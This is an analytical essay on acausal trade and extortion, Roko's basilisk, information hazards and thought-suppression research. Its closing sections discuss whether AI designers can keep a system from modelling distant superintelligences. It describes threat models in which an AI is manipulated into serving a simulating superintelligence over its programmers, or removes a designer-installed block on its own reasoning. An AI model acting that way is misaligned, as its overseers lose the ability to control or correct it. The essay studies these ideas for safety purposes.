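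Cooperation does not require any two agents to make a deal. An agent may help others who could never help it, because agents that could help it face the same kind of choice and may reason the same way. The agent needs only a rough idea of what the cooperators value, and Oesterheld thinks the study of biological and cultural evolution can provide weak evidence about that. His practical advice is therefore general. He recommends promoting cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and leaving the details to smarter descendants.

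Knowing too much about the other participants can even spoil this kind of cooperation. If a participant reads the other 19 replies before writing her own, her choice no longer gives her any evidence about theirs, so she does better by defecting. A commenter quoted in the discussion of *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* contrasts this with ordinary acausal trade, where an agent usually wants to verify that its partner is cooperating and benefits from learning a lot about it. The commenter suspects that learning about partners hurts evidential cooperation, and adds that commitment races hardly make sense there. An agent that declines to model individuals could therefore take part in evidential cooperation with little loss.

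### What coarse trade is worth

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, turns the idea into a bargaining problem among agents who are unsure of one another's values. He sorts agents into types. When an agent adopts a compromise, it should expect others of its own type to adopt it too, so it loses some of the work they would have done for its values. It gains from the work that other types do for it. Let *p* be the agent's belief that any given distant agent is of another type, *G* what it gains from each such agent that compromises, and *L* what it loses for each agent of its own type. With just two types, the compromise pays if

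*p G* ≥ (1 − *p*) *L*.

With *G* = 10 and *L* = 2, *p* has to be at least one-sixth. An agent certain that everyone shares its values has nobody to trade with.

The gains also depend on how quickly extra resources lose their value. In one of Treutlein's examples, value grows with the square root of the resources that agents spend on it. Suppose there are two types with matching beliefs, and each agent gives a share *s* of its resources to the other type's values. Its expected value is then proportional to

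(1 − *p*) √(1 − *s*) + *p* √*s*.

Without trade this is 1 − *p*, and with the best choice of *s* it is √((1 − *p*)² + *p*²).

| Belief that a distant agent is of the other type | Best share to give away | Gain from trade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.6% |

When *p* is low, halving it cuts the gain to about a quarter of its size, because each side expects fewer partners and receives less from each. Treutlein finds that the gains shrink more slowly if value grows with the logarithm of resources.

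The gain from coarse trade also shrinks when distant agents' values are more varied. If half of all distant agents share the agent's values and the other half divide equally among ten unrelated sets of values, the same calculation gives a gain of about 5 per cent instead of 41. Coarse trade is therefore worth most when it serves something that many kinds of agent want.

### Do agents with different values think alike?

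Evidential cooperation works only if an agent's choice is evidence about what agents with different values will choose. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that it is, at least for humans and early AIs and probably for superintelligences too. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values. Treutlein's framework can accommodate this doubt because it treats uncertainty about similarity as part of an agent's beliefs about other types. If DiGiovanni is right, the effective value of *p* and the gain are both close to zero.

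Agents that reason similarly may also both defect. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) quotes language models playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against an agent after being told how similar it was to them. In one response at 80 per cent similarity, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 calculated that cooperating was worth 1.6 on average and defecting 1.4, so it cooperated. In another response at the same level, it argued that both players would see that defecting is better whatever the other does, and it defected. It gave that argument even at 100 per cent. Two perfectly similar agents can thus predict each other correctly and both defect. These are single responses in a small game, but they suggest that similarity leads to cooperation only if the agents treat it as a reason to cooperate.

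*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a formal account of agents that treat their own deliberation as evidence about anyone who seems to deliberate similarly. These agents settle into stable behaviour that takes the true similarities into account. The humans in Critch's story would find it hard to estimate how similar a distant agent is to them.

### Trading with everyone at once

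Critch's advice to think about shared norms instead of single partners also addresses the problem of variety. If a civilisation provides what distant civilisations in general would value, many of them may reward it together. He thinks each civilisation also has some influence over the norms, partly by refusing certain kinds of deal.

He expects many of these norms to concern boundaries, such as a cell membrane, a garden fence or a national border. He thinks "get my consent before entering my home" is more likely to be a norm across the cosmos than "follow this season's fashions", because any reflective being can see the boundary and guess that others see it too. He regards moral philosophy as a rough, long-running version of this search.

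Wei Dai asked why civilisations would settle on norms when they could each work out their own values and then merge them into one set. Critch replied that merging leaves a civilisation vulnerable, since a partner might exaggerate its preferences to gain more weight. He said they would therefore need norms about how to merge. Wei Dai also pointed out that if most civilisations lose control of their AIs, most potential partners may be AIs with accidental goals, which are even harder to guess.

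The reviewer also argues that human ethics probably reflects peculiarities of humans and of Earth, while the real norms may depend on facts nobody here knows. If most civilisations happened to hate logarithmic spirals, humans would be breaking the norm without knowing it. The reviewer adds that Critch has produced little convincing mathematics for the role of boundaries, and that other civilisations might not count humans as members at all, or might object to how humans treat animals.

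Critch took the idea further in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), which asks what moral answers a very diverse population of intelligent beings would converge on if each were trying to give the same answer as the rest. They may use only widely shared background knowledge, such as the pressures that shape successful civilisations. A commenter objects that the result depends on how one frames the question. A civilisation that robs outsiders might agree that "stealing is bad" is the expected answer, but find it more natural to ask separately about stealing from insiders and stealing from outsiders, and converge on approving of the latter.

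Some parts of the norm may hold despite these objections, since hardly any agent wants to be invaded. But the more an agent has to guess about the details, the less it can gain from trade.

### Does coarse knowledge let threats in?

One anxious reader of *Worrying less about acausal extortion* found Critch's account a bit scarier than the simulation story. The worry is reasonable, because an agent can discover threats as well as offers through short arguments.

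In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) says there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more powerful beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. The host could influence places it can't reach by acting on predictions of what agents there will do, as an acausal extorter does. Bostrom presents this as a reason to respect the host's norms and become a good partner. But the host could use the same predictions either to reward agents who respect its norms with things they value or to threaten those who don't with things they hate.

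A coarse modeller can handle this if it treats lost trade differently from punishment. Critch's embargo only withholds a benefit, so an agent can weigh that loss like any other. The agent can refuse any norm whose enforcement would leave it worse off than if the other side had never considered the agent. This is a refusal policy, so it doesn't protect an agent that relies on ignorance because it can't refuse.

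Treutlein shows that threats can also affect a bargain when nobody makes a threat. Bargaining solutions start from a disagreement point, which is what each side gets without a compromise. Suppose two agents divide 100 units and each gets nothing without a deal. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. If the disagreement point includes 40 units of harm that the first agent could do to the second without losing anything itself, the split becomes 70 to 30. With 120 units of harm, it becomes 110 to −10, and the second agent would have done better by staying out.

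Treutlein says coercion should not matter in evidential cooperation, which involves no explicit threats, but admits it might matter for the same reason that bargaining does. Bargaining could start from what each agent would do for itself, without threats, which avoids the problem. But two agents may then cooperate in a way that harms a third, and sometimes no compromise improves on this starting point without giving some group a reason to break away. He suggests a different starting point that guarantees stability, but leaves the choice of starting point open.

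A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *Acausal normalcy* supposes that anyone who tries to exploit the norms automatically drops out of the set of cooperators. Losing that status deprives an extorter of trade, but it won't stop one that expects to gain more from threats.

### Adding trade to the earlier figures

In the earlier example, an ignorant agent and an informed refuser each lost 1 unit on average to threats, and an informed complier lost 4. Suppose that a trading partner exists with probability 0.1 and that trade with it is worth 10 units. Trade is then worth 1 unit in expectation to any agent able to take part. The ignorant agent cannot trade and stays at −1, while the refuser rises to 0 and the complier to −3.

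The next table also shows larger amounts of expected trade. Its last row describes an agent that models coarsely and collects 60 per cent of the trade without exposing itself to extra threats.

| Agent | No trade | Expected trade of 1 | Expected trade of 3 | Expected trade of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Informed, refuses | −1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Informed, complies | −4 | −3 | −1 | 1 |
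| Models coarsely | −1 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 2 |

The refuser beats the ignorant agent by the full value of trade, however small. It still does better, by a smaller margin, if it is too suspicious. For example, a refuser that mistakes half of all offers for threats ends with a payoff of −0.5 when the expected value of trade is 1.

The complier does better than the ignorant agent once expected trade exceeds 3, which would require a more than 30 per cent chance of a partner or a trade worth more than 30. Above that threshold, even an agent that gives in to every threat it understands should model other agents rather than stay ignorant. The complier does better than the coarse modeller only when expected trade exceeds 7.5.

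An agent may not know whether it would refuse a threat. If it would refuse with probability *r*, and extorters can foresee whether it will, then modeling them is better than staying ignorant when *r* is greater than 1 − *T*/3, where *T* is the expected gain from trade. If *T* is 1, the agent has to be more than two-thirds sure that it would refuse.

Coarse modelling leaves less room for error if the agent would comply with threats. With *T* at 1, the agent gains 0.6 units from coarse modelling but loses 20 units to each threat, so coarse modelling stops being worthwhile if it raises the chance of a threat by more than 3 percentage points.

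### Is acausal trade worth pursuing at all?

The case for trade is that if the universe is large enough to contain enormous numbers of agents who reason alike, a small sacrifice by each could bring everyone a large benefit, as in Oesterheld's choice between 1 unit and 100. A superintelligence could offer far more than humans can, and Bostrom thinks other members of the host would value it as a trading partner. Oesterheld suggests that perhaps the most important practical step is to make sure future superintelligent AIs reason correctly about decision theory. Designers who permanently stopped an AI from thinking about distant agents would give up most of what he hopes to gain.

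The gains from this kind of trade depend on several doubtful assumptions. The universe has to contain suitable agents, a non-causal decision theory has to be right, and the other agents have to care about what happens here. Their choices also have to correlate with the agent's despite differences in values, which DiGiovanni disputes. Even if all these assumptions hold, the agent may guess wrongly about what the others want. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists work on evidential cooperation up to 2025, but notes that the topic is not currently a research priority for the group.

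For humans and limited AI systems, the case against looking for trading partners seems stronger at present. They have little to offer a distant civilisation and can hardly tell what it would want, so they lose little by remaining ignorant. That case could weaken for a system that controls far more resources and understands decision theory much better. If such a system has committed to refusing threats, as the 2025 post on commitment races proposed, it could then look for partners.

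The agent may lose little by waiting. Critch expects the norms to give civilisations time to work them out, since everyone would prefer norms that others have a fair chance of discovering. Bostrom agrees that the host might care much more about what a later, more powerful humanity does. But he warns that some prudential reasons for cooperating may depend on uncertainty that a better-informed civilisation will no longer have. Like the participant who has read the other replies, an agent that puts off trade until it knows everyone's position may no longer have any reason to be generous.

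### Questions the agent would have to avoid

A strict rule against modelling distant agents also affects subjects that have nothing to do with trade. An AI could hardly study the Fermi paradox without asking what alien civilisations would do. The rule might also restrict work on the ideas that lead Bostrom to expect a cosmic host. These include the argument that people may be living in a simulation, theories of an infinite universe, the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, and what one's own existence implies about how many observers there are. The rule would apply to modelling superintelligences that humans build later, too.

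An AI could still calculate the curvature of space or the odds that a planet has water. It would have to stop when its work required it to consider what intelligent beings elsewhere might want, and a designer would have to specify where that point lies. The same difficulty arises in ethics, where Bostrom recommends imagining how a moral question would look to observers who evolved differently. This is a useful check on human bias, but a strict rule might forbid it.

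## Should people avoid thinking about acausal threats?

In an angry comment under Roko's July 2010 post on LessWrong, Yudkowsky told people not to think about acausal extorters, a rule he later recommended for AI systems too. The comment became well known largely because he then deleted the post and banned discussion of it on the site.

### The Roko episode

Yudkowsky proposed that a future AI should do what humanity would want if people could think it through properly. LessWrong's account of the affair, *Roko's basilisk*, explains that Roko was attacking this proposal. Such an AI would want to exist as soon as possible, so Roko suggested that it might punish anyone who had known about the risk of human extinction and had not given all their disposable income to reducing it. He thought it would single out people who had considered this argument, because they had the best chance of simulating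 the AI in their heads. He concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind.

Many later accounts got Roko's argument backwards by describing it as an appeal for donations. According to *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, when one commenter predicted that threats of torture would bring out a mob with pitchforks instead of more money, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side.

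Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and told readers, in capital letters, not to think about superintelligences that might blackmail them in enough detail to give those superintelligences a reason to carry out the blackmail. He said people should leave any worthwhile acausal trade to a future AI they could trust. He doubted that anyone careless enough to break the rule knew enough to be in danger, and wasn't sure that he knew enough himself.

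Yudkowsky then deleted Roko's post and its discussion, and banned the subject for several years. His reasons were that the post might give superintelligences a motive to carry out threats, and that it might give people nightmares. Roko had reported that someone at Yudkowsky's research institute was already having them.

The ban made the story famous. A few months later, an anonymous editor added it to RationalWiki's article about LessWrong, and RationalWiki eventually gave it its own page. In 2014 the webcomic xkcd mentioned it, and the magazine Slate called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. *Todays xkcd*, a LessWrong thread about the comic, drew 234 comments. One user there noticed that RationalWiki's page came near the top of Google's results and suggested that LessWrong publish a page explaining what its members actually thought.

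### The case for deleting it

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) provides terms for describing the norm that Yudkowsky was trying to enforce. It classifies information hazards by how the information spreads and what kind of harm it does.

Several of Bostrom's categories fit acausal threats. In an idea hazard, a general idea is dangerous even without detailed data. In a knowing-too-much hazard, a person becomes a target because of what he knows. In a commitment hazard, information weakens someone's ability to commit credibly, as when Bob reads Alice's letter and can no longer stick to his decision not to pay. Bostrom also describes attention hazards, where drawing attention to a dangerous idea raises the risk even if the idea is already public.

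Information hazards involve true information, so Roko's argument counts as one only if some version of it is correct. Yudkowsky later said he had never believed Roko's version. He feared that an unknown variant might survive the obvious objections, and he thought it hardly mattered how likely the variants were, because none could benefit anyone who learned of them.

This reasoning is sound if the benefit really is zero, because any chance of harm then outweighs it. But a person who is going to come across the argument anyway benefits from hearing the replies to it. Few people would have come across it in 2010, but the case for silence became much weaker once the ban had made the argument famous and many newcomers to LessWrong were likely to hear of it.

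Bostrom warned against conspicuous suppression, and LessWrong quotes his remark that "in many cases, the best response is no response". Deleting a post that many people had already read was very conspicuous.

Censorship does not necessarily backfire. A commenter under *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out that people hear only about the censorship that fails. He cites a Reddit technology forum where a bot removed every post about Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. LessWrong's account also cautions that the Roko affair is a single, unusual case.

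### Would a future AI carry out the threat?

Yudkowsky's 2014 statement gives several reasons why the threat should fail against people. The first is that an AI that reasons causally gains nothing by punishing anyone afterwards. He concedes that this is not enough, because several other decision theories, including his own, recommend cooperating in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and an AI that followed one of them might carry out a threat for similar reasons. LessWrong adds that nobody has formally shown that such theories give in to blackmail, and argues that a theory that did would probably not be the right one. This is somewhat reassuring about targets that reason ideally, but people do not.

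His next point is that the AI would rather bluff. The earlier model of the extorter's decision can be adapted to test this. Let *s* be the chance that a person complies if the AI is sincere, and *b* the chance that he complies if it is bluffing. As before, the AI gains *g* from compliance and loses *k* by carrying out the punishment. Leaving aside the effort of setting up the threat, which is the same either way, sincerity is worth *s g* − (1 − *s*) *k* and bluffing is worth *b g*. The AI should therefore be sincere only if

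(*s* − *b*) *g* > (1 − *s*) *k*.

If people cannot tell a sincere AI from a bluffing one, *s* equals *b* and the AI should bluff, however much their help is worth to it. If they can tell them apart even slightly, the best choice depends on how much their help is worth. With *s* at 0.5 and *k* at 1, sincerity is better than bluffing only if it raises the chance of compliance by more than 5 percentage points when *g* is 10, or more than 0.05 percentage points when *g* is 1,000.

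This supports the earlier objection that an AI might punish people to gain even a tiny increase in compliance, if it valued the prize enormously. But the threat would have to increase compliance, and a sincere one might reduce it, because people convinced that an AI would really torture them might turn against it.

The argument therefore depends on how closely a person's behaviour can track the AI's real intentions. The AI in Roko's story doesn't exist yet when people decide whether to help it, so they can learn its intentions only by reasoning about it. Yudkowsky says that nobody, including him, knows enough about such an AI to get blackmailed this way, even on purpose.

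A commenter under *Worrying less about acausal extortion* adds that understanding a decision theory is different from implementing it. Someone may follow every step of an argument for updateless choice and still decide as people usually do, from habit, mood and friends' opinions. An AI trying to influence them would have to predict all of this, and their views on decision theory might make very little difference.

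Yudkowsky's claim about knowledge is the strongest part of the statement, but it applies only to humans as they are now. Another commenter agreed that extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but worried about what will happen after advanced AI exists, when the argument from human ignorance will no longer apply.

### A dissent from April 2026

In April 2026, the LessWrong user Horosphere published a post arguing that the threat may work on people after all. Readers downvoted it, but it answers Yudkowsky more directly than most discussions of the subject do.

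Horosphere's main argument is that a person needs to understand only the part of a superintelligence's reasoning that bears on whether to punish him, not most of its mind. That reasoning may be short enough to fit in a forum post. If distant civilisations can find shared norms through short arguments, as Critch believes, a person might find a threat in the same way.

A bluffing AI could have considered the same short argument as a sincere one. Horosphere responds to this problem by arguing that in a logical decision theory, the same reasoning determines both what the person concludes and what the AI does, so the AI can't work through the argument and then ignore it. But Horosphere accepts that if the AI has good grounds to discard the argument, the person was wrong to find it convincing. To be sure of the threat, the person would have to know that nothing else a superintelligence understands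 gives it such grounds, which is very close to the knowledge that Yudkowsky said nobody has.

Horosphere considers a threat from an AI too likely to dismiss, but doesn't claim to have shown that any AI is making one. Because the imagined punishment is extreme, even a small probability of it might seem to justify complying. The post suggests that people who have already thought about the threat in depth would be better off helping AI arrive sooner.

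It doesn't follow that a person should comply with such a threat, because other possible AIs might make the opposite demand. Suppose he sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI will punish him for not helping it, and the same chance that a rival AI will punish him just as severely for helping the first. Complying then leaves his risk unchanged. A few months earlier, Horosphere had asked LessWrong users for strong counterarguments. When one user raised this possibility, Horosphere replied that the familiar version of the threat was likelier because more people had thought of it. But a story's popularity online is poor evidence about which AI people will build or what goals it will have. Complying also rewards whoever can describe the worst punishment.

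A commenter on the post proposed separating two questions. The first is whether an AI is blackmailing particular people now, which is empirical and would best be investigated by looking for those people. The second is whether a non-human agent could rationally respond to such blackmail, which is theoretical. Horosphere replied that some people are trying to appease the AI whether or not it will ever exist, and offered the post itself as a possible example.

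That answer is probably true, but it shows only that a frightening story can change what people do, which can happen even if no extorter exists. Showing that acausal extortion works on humans also requires evidence that some future AI has a reason to punish them, and the behaviour of frightened readers doesn't provide it.

Horosphere's experience also shows a limit of deliberate ignorance. Horosphere first dismissed the threat on causal grounds, though with some unease, then found it convincing after learning about functional decision theory. Horosphere would not have become preoccupied with the subject if there had ever been a chance to avoid it while knowing the danger. But a reader can hardly know the danger before knowing roughly what the argument is, and by then it may be too late to avoid it.

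Someone who already knows the argument can still refuse to pay. LessWrong quotes Yudkowsky on a game in which two players must agree on how to split some money or both get nothing. If he thinks $5 is fair and the other player insists on $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below five-sixths. The other player then expects just under $5, so demanding more than a fair share gains nothing. An extorter deserves no share, so by the same reasoning its target should never pay.

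### People who cannot stop worrying

*Worrying less about acausal extortion*, Raemon's answers for worried readers, reports that about once a month a distressed newcomer wrote to LessWrong. Other users would explain why there was nothing to fear, and the newcomer would reply with a special case the explanation hadn't covered. In Raemon's experience, explanations never fully satisfied these people, because they still suspected they had misunderstood something.

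Raemon thinks many people who worry about acausal extortion are caught in a loop in which worrying produces more worry. Some may have been anxious for an unrelated reason and then attached the anxiety to this idea. He advises them to find something else interesting to think about, to sleep and exercise, and perhaps to ask a friend for one or two serious conversations aimed at moving on. He also recommends therapy, and guesses that more than 30 per cent of people who worry about acausal extortion for over a month have symptoms of depression or anxiety that deserve medical attention. A commenter adds that a therapist can help without understanding acausal trade.

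These are informal observations. Raemon hears from people who post on LessWrong, and anyone satisfied by an explanation would have less reason to keep posting. He says he doesn't know what works and has never seen anyone go from very worried to not worried. But he knows roughly 100 people who take acausal trade seriously and live calmly, so thinking about the subject doesn't always cause distress.

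Raemon also argues that people should leave the subject alone, because either thinking about acausal threats is dangerous or worrying about them is mostly a waste of time. This is slightly oversimplified, since some thinking might help a person refuse threats or help researchers design AIs that can. But a person can resolve not to comply without studying any extorter, and few readers will design an AI.

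One commenter objected that advice to move on will annoy people who want the question answered. He thought the better reason to stop is that nobody yet knows how to make progress on some important questions. A reader can accept this reason without deciding whether the threat is real.

Yudkowsky's original rule may be worse for an anxious person than no rule. It forbids thinking in "sufficient detail", but nobody knows how much detail is sufficient, so readers can never be sure they have obeyed it. One commenter on Raemon's post had worried about acausal extortion for around ten months. He believed that ignoring such ideas was wise, but he mainly feared that he had already thought about them too much. Reading more about the subject, including Raemon's post, had left him feeling stuck.

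### Can people suppress a thought?

*Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wegner et al., 1987) describes the best-known experiment on whether people can stop thinking about something on purpose. Students spent five minutes saying aloud whatever came into their heads. The experimenters told them not to think of a white bear and to ring a bell whenever they did. On average, they thought of it more than once a minute. When the experimenters then asked them to think of the bear, they did so more often than students who had been told to do so from the start.

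This later increase is called a rebound. In a second experiment, Wegner's team asked some students to think of a red Volkswagen instead whenever the bear came to mind. These students had a smaller rebound, which gives some support to Raemon's suggestion of turning to something else.

In a 2001 meta-analysis of 28 controlled studies, Abramowitz, Tolin and Street found a small to moderate rebound in unwanted thoughts after people tried to suppress them. *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, a 2020 meta-analysis of 31 studies by Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, also found a rebound. While people were still trying to suppress a thought, it became more frequent only if they were also doing another demanding mental task.

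A white bear is a neutral image, and most of these experiments gave people little practice. In *Improving Mental Health by Training the Suppression of Unwanted Thoughts* (2023), Zulkayda Mamat and Michael Anderson had people practise suppressing their own fears. They asked 120 people in 16 countries to list hopes, routine events and fears about the future, with a reminder word for each. Over three days of online training, 61 of them practised suppressing their fears, while the others practised on neutral events. Participants looked at the reminder word, briefly acknowledged the event and then blocked any further thought of it, without distracting themselves.

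The suppressed fears became less vivid and caused less anxiety, and these benefits remained three months later. Six of the 61 reported that suppressed fears had become more vivid, but this happened about as often with events that nobody had suppressed. Participants with likely post-traumatic stress benefited most. Their scores on measures of poor mental health fell by 16 per cent on average if they had suppressed fears, compared with 5 per cent for similar participants who had suppressed neutral events.

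The trial is better evidence about frightened readers than the white bear study is, because its participants imagined future events that they dreaded. However, Mamat and Anderson didn't test fears that rest on a philosophical argument. Unlike most people who fear an illness, someone who fears acausal extortion may believe that thinking about it will cause it, and may treat every stray thought as a new danger.

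Even successful suppression would not make anyone ignorant in the way the defence requires. Participants in the trial still knew what they had been afraid of, and someone who had worked out an extorter's demand and then learned to keep it out of mind could still recall it and comply. In the earlier model, ignorance had to be almost perfect to protect an agent who was sure to comply when the prize was enormous. Wegner's students could not avoid thinking about a bear for a minute. Training can plausibly make people less distressed, but anyone who needed protection from a real extorter would have to rely on refusing.

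### What silence costs

While the ban was in force, LessWrong users could not easily correct what other sites wrote about them. RationalWiki's editors misread Roko's purpose, and since the original post was gone, their page remained the main source for years. Slate's article described LessWrong users as "freaked out" by an argument that most of those who discussed it had rejected. Gwern, a long-standing user quoted on LessWrong, says only a few members ever seemed to take it very seriously. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* blames much of the mythology on LessWrong's moderation.

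Secrecy also weakens the reassurance that experts can offer, because an argument that nobody can examine does little to calm a reader who fears the experts have missed something. In 2014, Yudkowsky mentioned further obstacles to the threat that he wouldn't discuss, in case someone found a way around the ones he had described. Horosphere considers whether these undisclosed arguments might be decisive, but can only guess.

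Avoiding the topic also holds back theoretical work. Nobody has yet formally defined an equilibrium in which agents trade but never blackmail each other, and researchers are unlikely to find one if they can't discuss how blackmail would work. This setback could matter more than the damage to LessWrong's reputation, because a capable AI may one day have to deal with threats that humans know too little to receive.

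Most of these drawbacks come from forbidding discussion, and a person can decline to work out what a particular extorter wants without forbidding others to talk about it. This is sensible for most people, since they have almost nothing to gain from working it out and some will lose sleep over it. The likely harm is anxiety, and there is little reason to think that someone who has already read Roko's argument is in danger from a future AI. LessWrong has since lifted the ban and keeps a public explanation of the affair. One person who replied to Horosphere hoped that a few specialists could study the remaining problems without the idea troubling everyone else.

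## Would a capable AI keep a rule against modelling extorters?

Someone who has read Roko's argument can't choose to forget it, but designers might be able to build an AI that never considers acausal threats. Arbital recommends a rule of this kind for the first advanced AI systems, while accepting that such systems would be under some pressure to break it. Most of the disagreement is about how strong that pressure would be and whether a capable AI would have good reason to break the rule.

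### What the rule is meant to prevent

The recommendation covers any AI that is not a "Sovereign", Arbital's word for a fully autonomous AI that pursues its own view of what is best. A more limited AI would carry out particular tasks for its programmers. Arbital lists four dangers if such an AI thinks about alien superintelligences: it could be blackmailed, a mind it simulates could escape, beings it simulates could be harmed, and it could come to believe that it is living in a simulation and that whoever runs the simulation is the true cause of everything it observes.

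Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* explains how this belief could turn an AI against its programmers. Suppose an AI tries to do what its programmers really want, and identifies them as whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. A distant superintelligence runs a million copies of this AI with the same experiences. If the AI on Earth works this out and thinks it is equally likely to be any of these AIs, including the original, it will conclude it is almost certainly a copy. It then takes the superintelligence to be the cause of the keystrokes, so it starts serving the superintelligence without any change in its goals.

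This works only if the AI has goals that depend on who is behind its experiences. The AI must also expect distant superintelligences to care about what happens on Earth and to use a decision theory that lets them exert acausal influence. Such a superintelligence would give up little by running a million simulations that each needed little computing power, if they won it everything the AI might one day control. It would do even better if the AI believed in the simulations without the superintelligence ever running them.

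A policy of refusing threats may not help, because nobody has threatened the AI and it thinks it is obeying its programmers. Declining to model distant superintelligences does help, since the immediate harm comes from the AI's own model of them. The rule could therefore be useful even for an AI that always refuses threats. Designers could also avoid goals that a mistaken belief can redirect. Arbital advises caution about any design in which beliefs alone could lead to catastrophe, with no check that the AI senses directly, such as a switch its programmers can press.

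One commenter on the page thought that an AI could solve the problem by learning from experience. If it is 99.999 per cent sure that it is in a simulation, its predictions will keep failing, and after a hundred failures it should conclude that it is not in one. This is about right if simulations often differ from Earth. If a simulated AI would notice something odd one time in ten, about 110 uneventful observations would reduce the AI's confidence to 50 per cent. But if the simulations match Earth exactly until the moment that matters, the AI will learn nothing by waiting. Another commenter replied that the belief might be true, because simulating an early AI takes so little computing power that a superintelligence could actually make the copies, in which case a defence that only corrects false beliefs would fail.

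### Christiano's objections

The comments on the main Arbital article contain a short debate about the danger of simulating a hostile superintelligence. A copy of the article titled *distant SIs* attributes the criticism to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and the reply to Yudkowsky.

Christiano was not worried. He thought the problem would arise only if speculating about aliens were a far better way to develop powerful AI than whatever people were already doing. That would require AI development on Earth to be very slow, which he considered a dead end for other reasons. He also expected any AI with so much computing power to be thinking about how to think. The outcome would then depend on whether it judges its own robustness accurately, a problem designers have to solve anyway. He also argued that a warning that AI researchers will dismiss as crazy needs unusually solid support,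 because weak warnings make it harder for anyone to raise real concerns that also sound crazy.

Yudkowsky replied that he had in mind an AI with enough computing power to be extremely dangerous, but with preferences designed so that it does only a fraction of what it could. A hostile mind simulated inside it could be smaller and still cause disaster, because that mind would have no such restraint. He agreed that he wouldn't start with this danger when talking to people who already found AI risk hard to take seriously.

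This is a good answer to Christiano's first point, since a mind can be dangerous without being anyone's best route to powerful AI. Yudkowsky doesn't address the point about self-knowledge, which matters more for extortion. An AI that knows how reliably it refuses threats can judge whether modelling extorters is safe, but one that overestimates its reliability will model them too soon and is also likely to think a rule against doing so is unnecessary.

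### Why one subject is hard to leave out

An AI with almost any goal can achieve more if it predicts better, so it has a general reason to improve its picture of the world. Arbital accepts that designers would have to counteract this reason in the case of potential extorters, and that a sufficiently advanced AI would otherwise come to think about them naturally, for instance by considering the Fermi paradox.

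Designers can't simply remove an AI's ability to model other minds, because the AI needs it to work out what a user wants. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* lists modelling distant superintelligences as one possible result of this ability, which could also lead an AI to foresee that its programmers may get in its way. A commenter on Arbital's page about simulated copies, apparently Christiano again, thought it "pretty futile" to try to stop sophisticated AIs from considering scenarios that humans can imagine, but was much more optimistic about preventing the harm by straightforward means.

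An epistemic exclusion is a design limit that keeps an AI from modelling some chosen part of reality, or allows it only a crude model. In *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky (2015) wrote that nobody had investigated how to make one reflectively stable, meaning that the AI would keep it after examining and modifying itself. The main obstacle is that most facts are connected to many others.

Yudkowsky asks how an AI could be very good at predicting everything except what is in your basement. Suppose you keep a freezer there. The AI can see your electricity bills and how much meat you buy, and it predicts both better if it adds a hidden variable that is high when the freezer is running. That variable serves as a model of the basement even though it isn't labelled as one.

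Yudkowsky imagines an even harder case, in which a good mathematician never learns whether 333 is prime. It would have to avoid adding up the digits, because they sum to 9, and any number whose digits sum to a multiple of 9 is divisible by 9. It would also be in trouble if someone asked it to multiply 3 by 111, because the answer would show that 333 is not prime.

An AI that has to predict other AIs might learn about extorters in a similar way. Suppose a rival company's AI has given in to a distant paperclip maximizer and is secretly preparing to make paperclips. To predict what the rival will do next, the first AI has to represent the rival's goal, which includes what the extorter demanded. The first AI may still not know about the punishment, but it is much closer to understanding the threat.

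### Would a partial exclusion be enough?

Yudkowsky answers that designers want an exclusion for practical reasons, so an imperfect version may be good enough. They could accept somewhat worse predictions about neighbouring facts, because they don't need an AI that both predicts everything else perfectly and knows nothing about the forbidden subject.

This is more convincing for some dangers than for others. If modelling people in too much detail might create sapient beings, halving the number of detailed models roughly halves the harm. Extortion is different because the extorter responds to the target's chance of complying. In the earlier model, an AI that was sure to comply with a threat it had modelled could deter the extorter only by keeping its chance of modelling the threat below 0.18, or below about 0.002 when the prize was a hundred times larger. An exclusion that works 99 per cent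 of the time leaves a chance of 0.01, which is low enough for the smaller prize but not for the larger one.

Designers can also reduce the prize. Suppose it is worth 1,000 to the extorter, but humans would stop the AI from delivering it 99 times out of 100. The extorter expects only 10 from an AI that complies, and the safe level returns to 0.18. This assumes that the extorter doesn't punish an AI that tried and failed. A partial exclusion is therefore most useful for an AI that people can still stop, which is roughly the kind Arbital describes, and offers much less protection to one that could take over a planet.

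Arbital's page about simulated copies also suggests safeguards that raise an alarm when an AI starts to imagine distant superintelligences planning how to manipulate it. An alarm is less demanding for designers than an exclusion, because they don't have to prevent the dangerous thought as long as someone notices it in time. But an alarm could miss a stand-in, like the hidden quantity in the basement example, as easily as a ban does.

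### An AI that finds the block

A 2024 forum post, *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, argues that an AI might remove an exclusion because it cares about the people who installed it.

The post imagines an AI built for a single task, such as putting two strawberries on a plate that are identical at the cellular level but not the molecular level. Its designers have given it the right preferences, but it has been improving itself, and they no longer understand its architecture well enough to control what it thinks about. It reads *True Names*, a story by Vernor Vinge in which hackers hunt an opponent whose slow replies suggest that he may not be on Earth. The AI realises that it can't be sure who its creators are either. It has to check whether they are human, whereas people largely assume this about each other because they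 belong to the same species.

While checking, it notices that something stops it from relating distant superintelligences to its own values. The block looks like a well-meant precaution by its creators. However, an alien superintelligence that had already manipulated the AI might have installed the same block and be posing as humanity. The AI wants to serve the real humanity, so it removes the block to find out who installed it. From then on it has to work out its own defences against manipulation, and the exclusion has achieved nothing.

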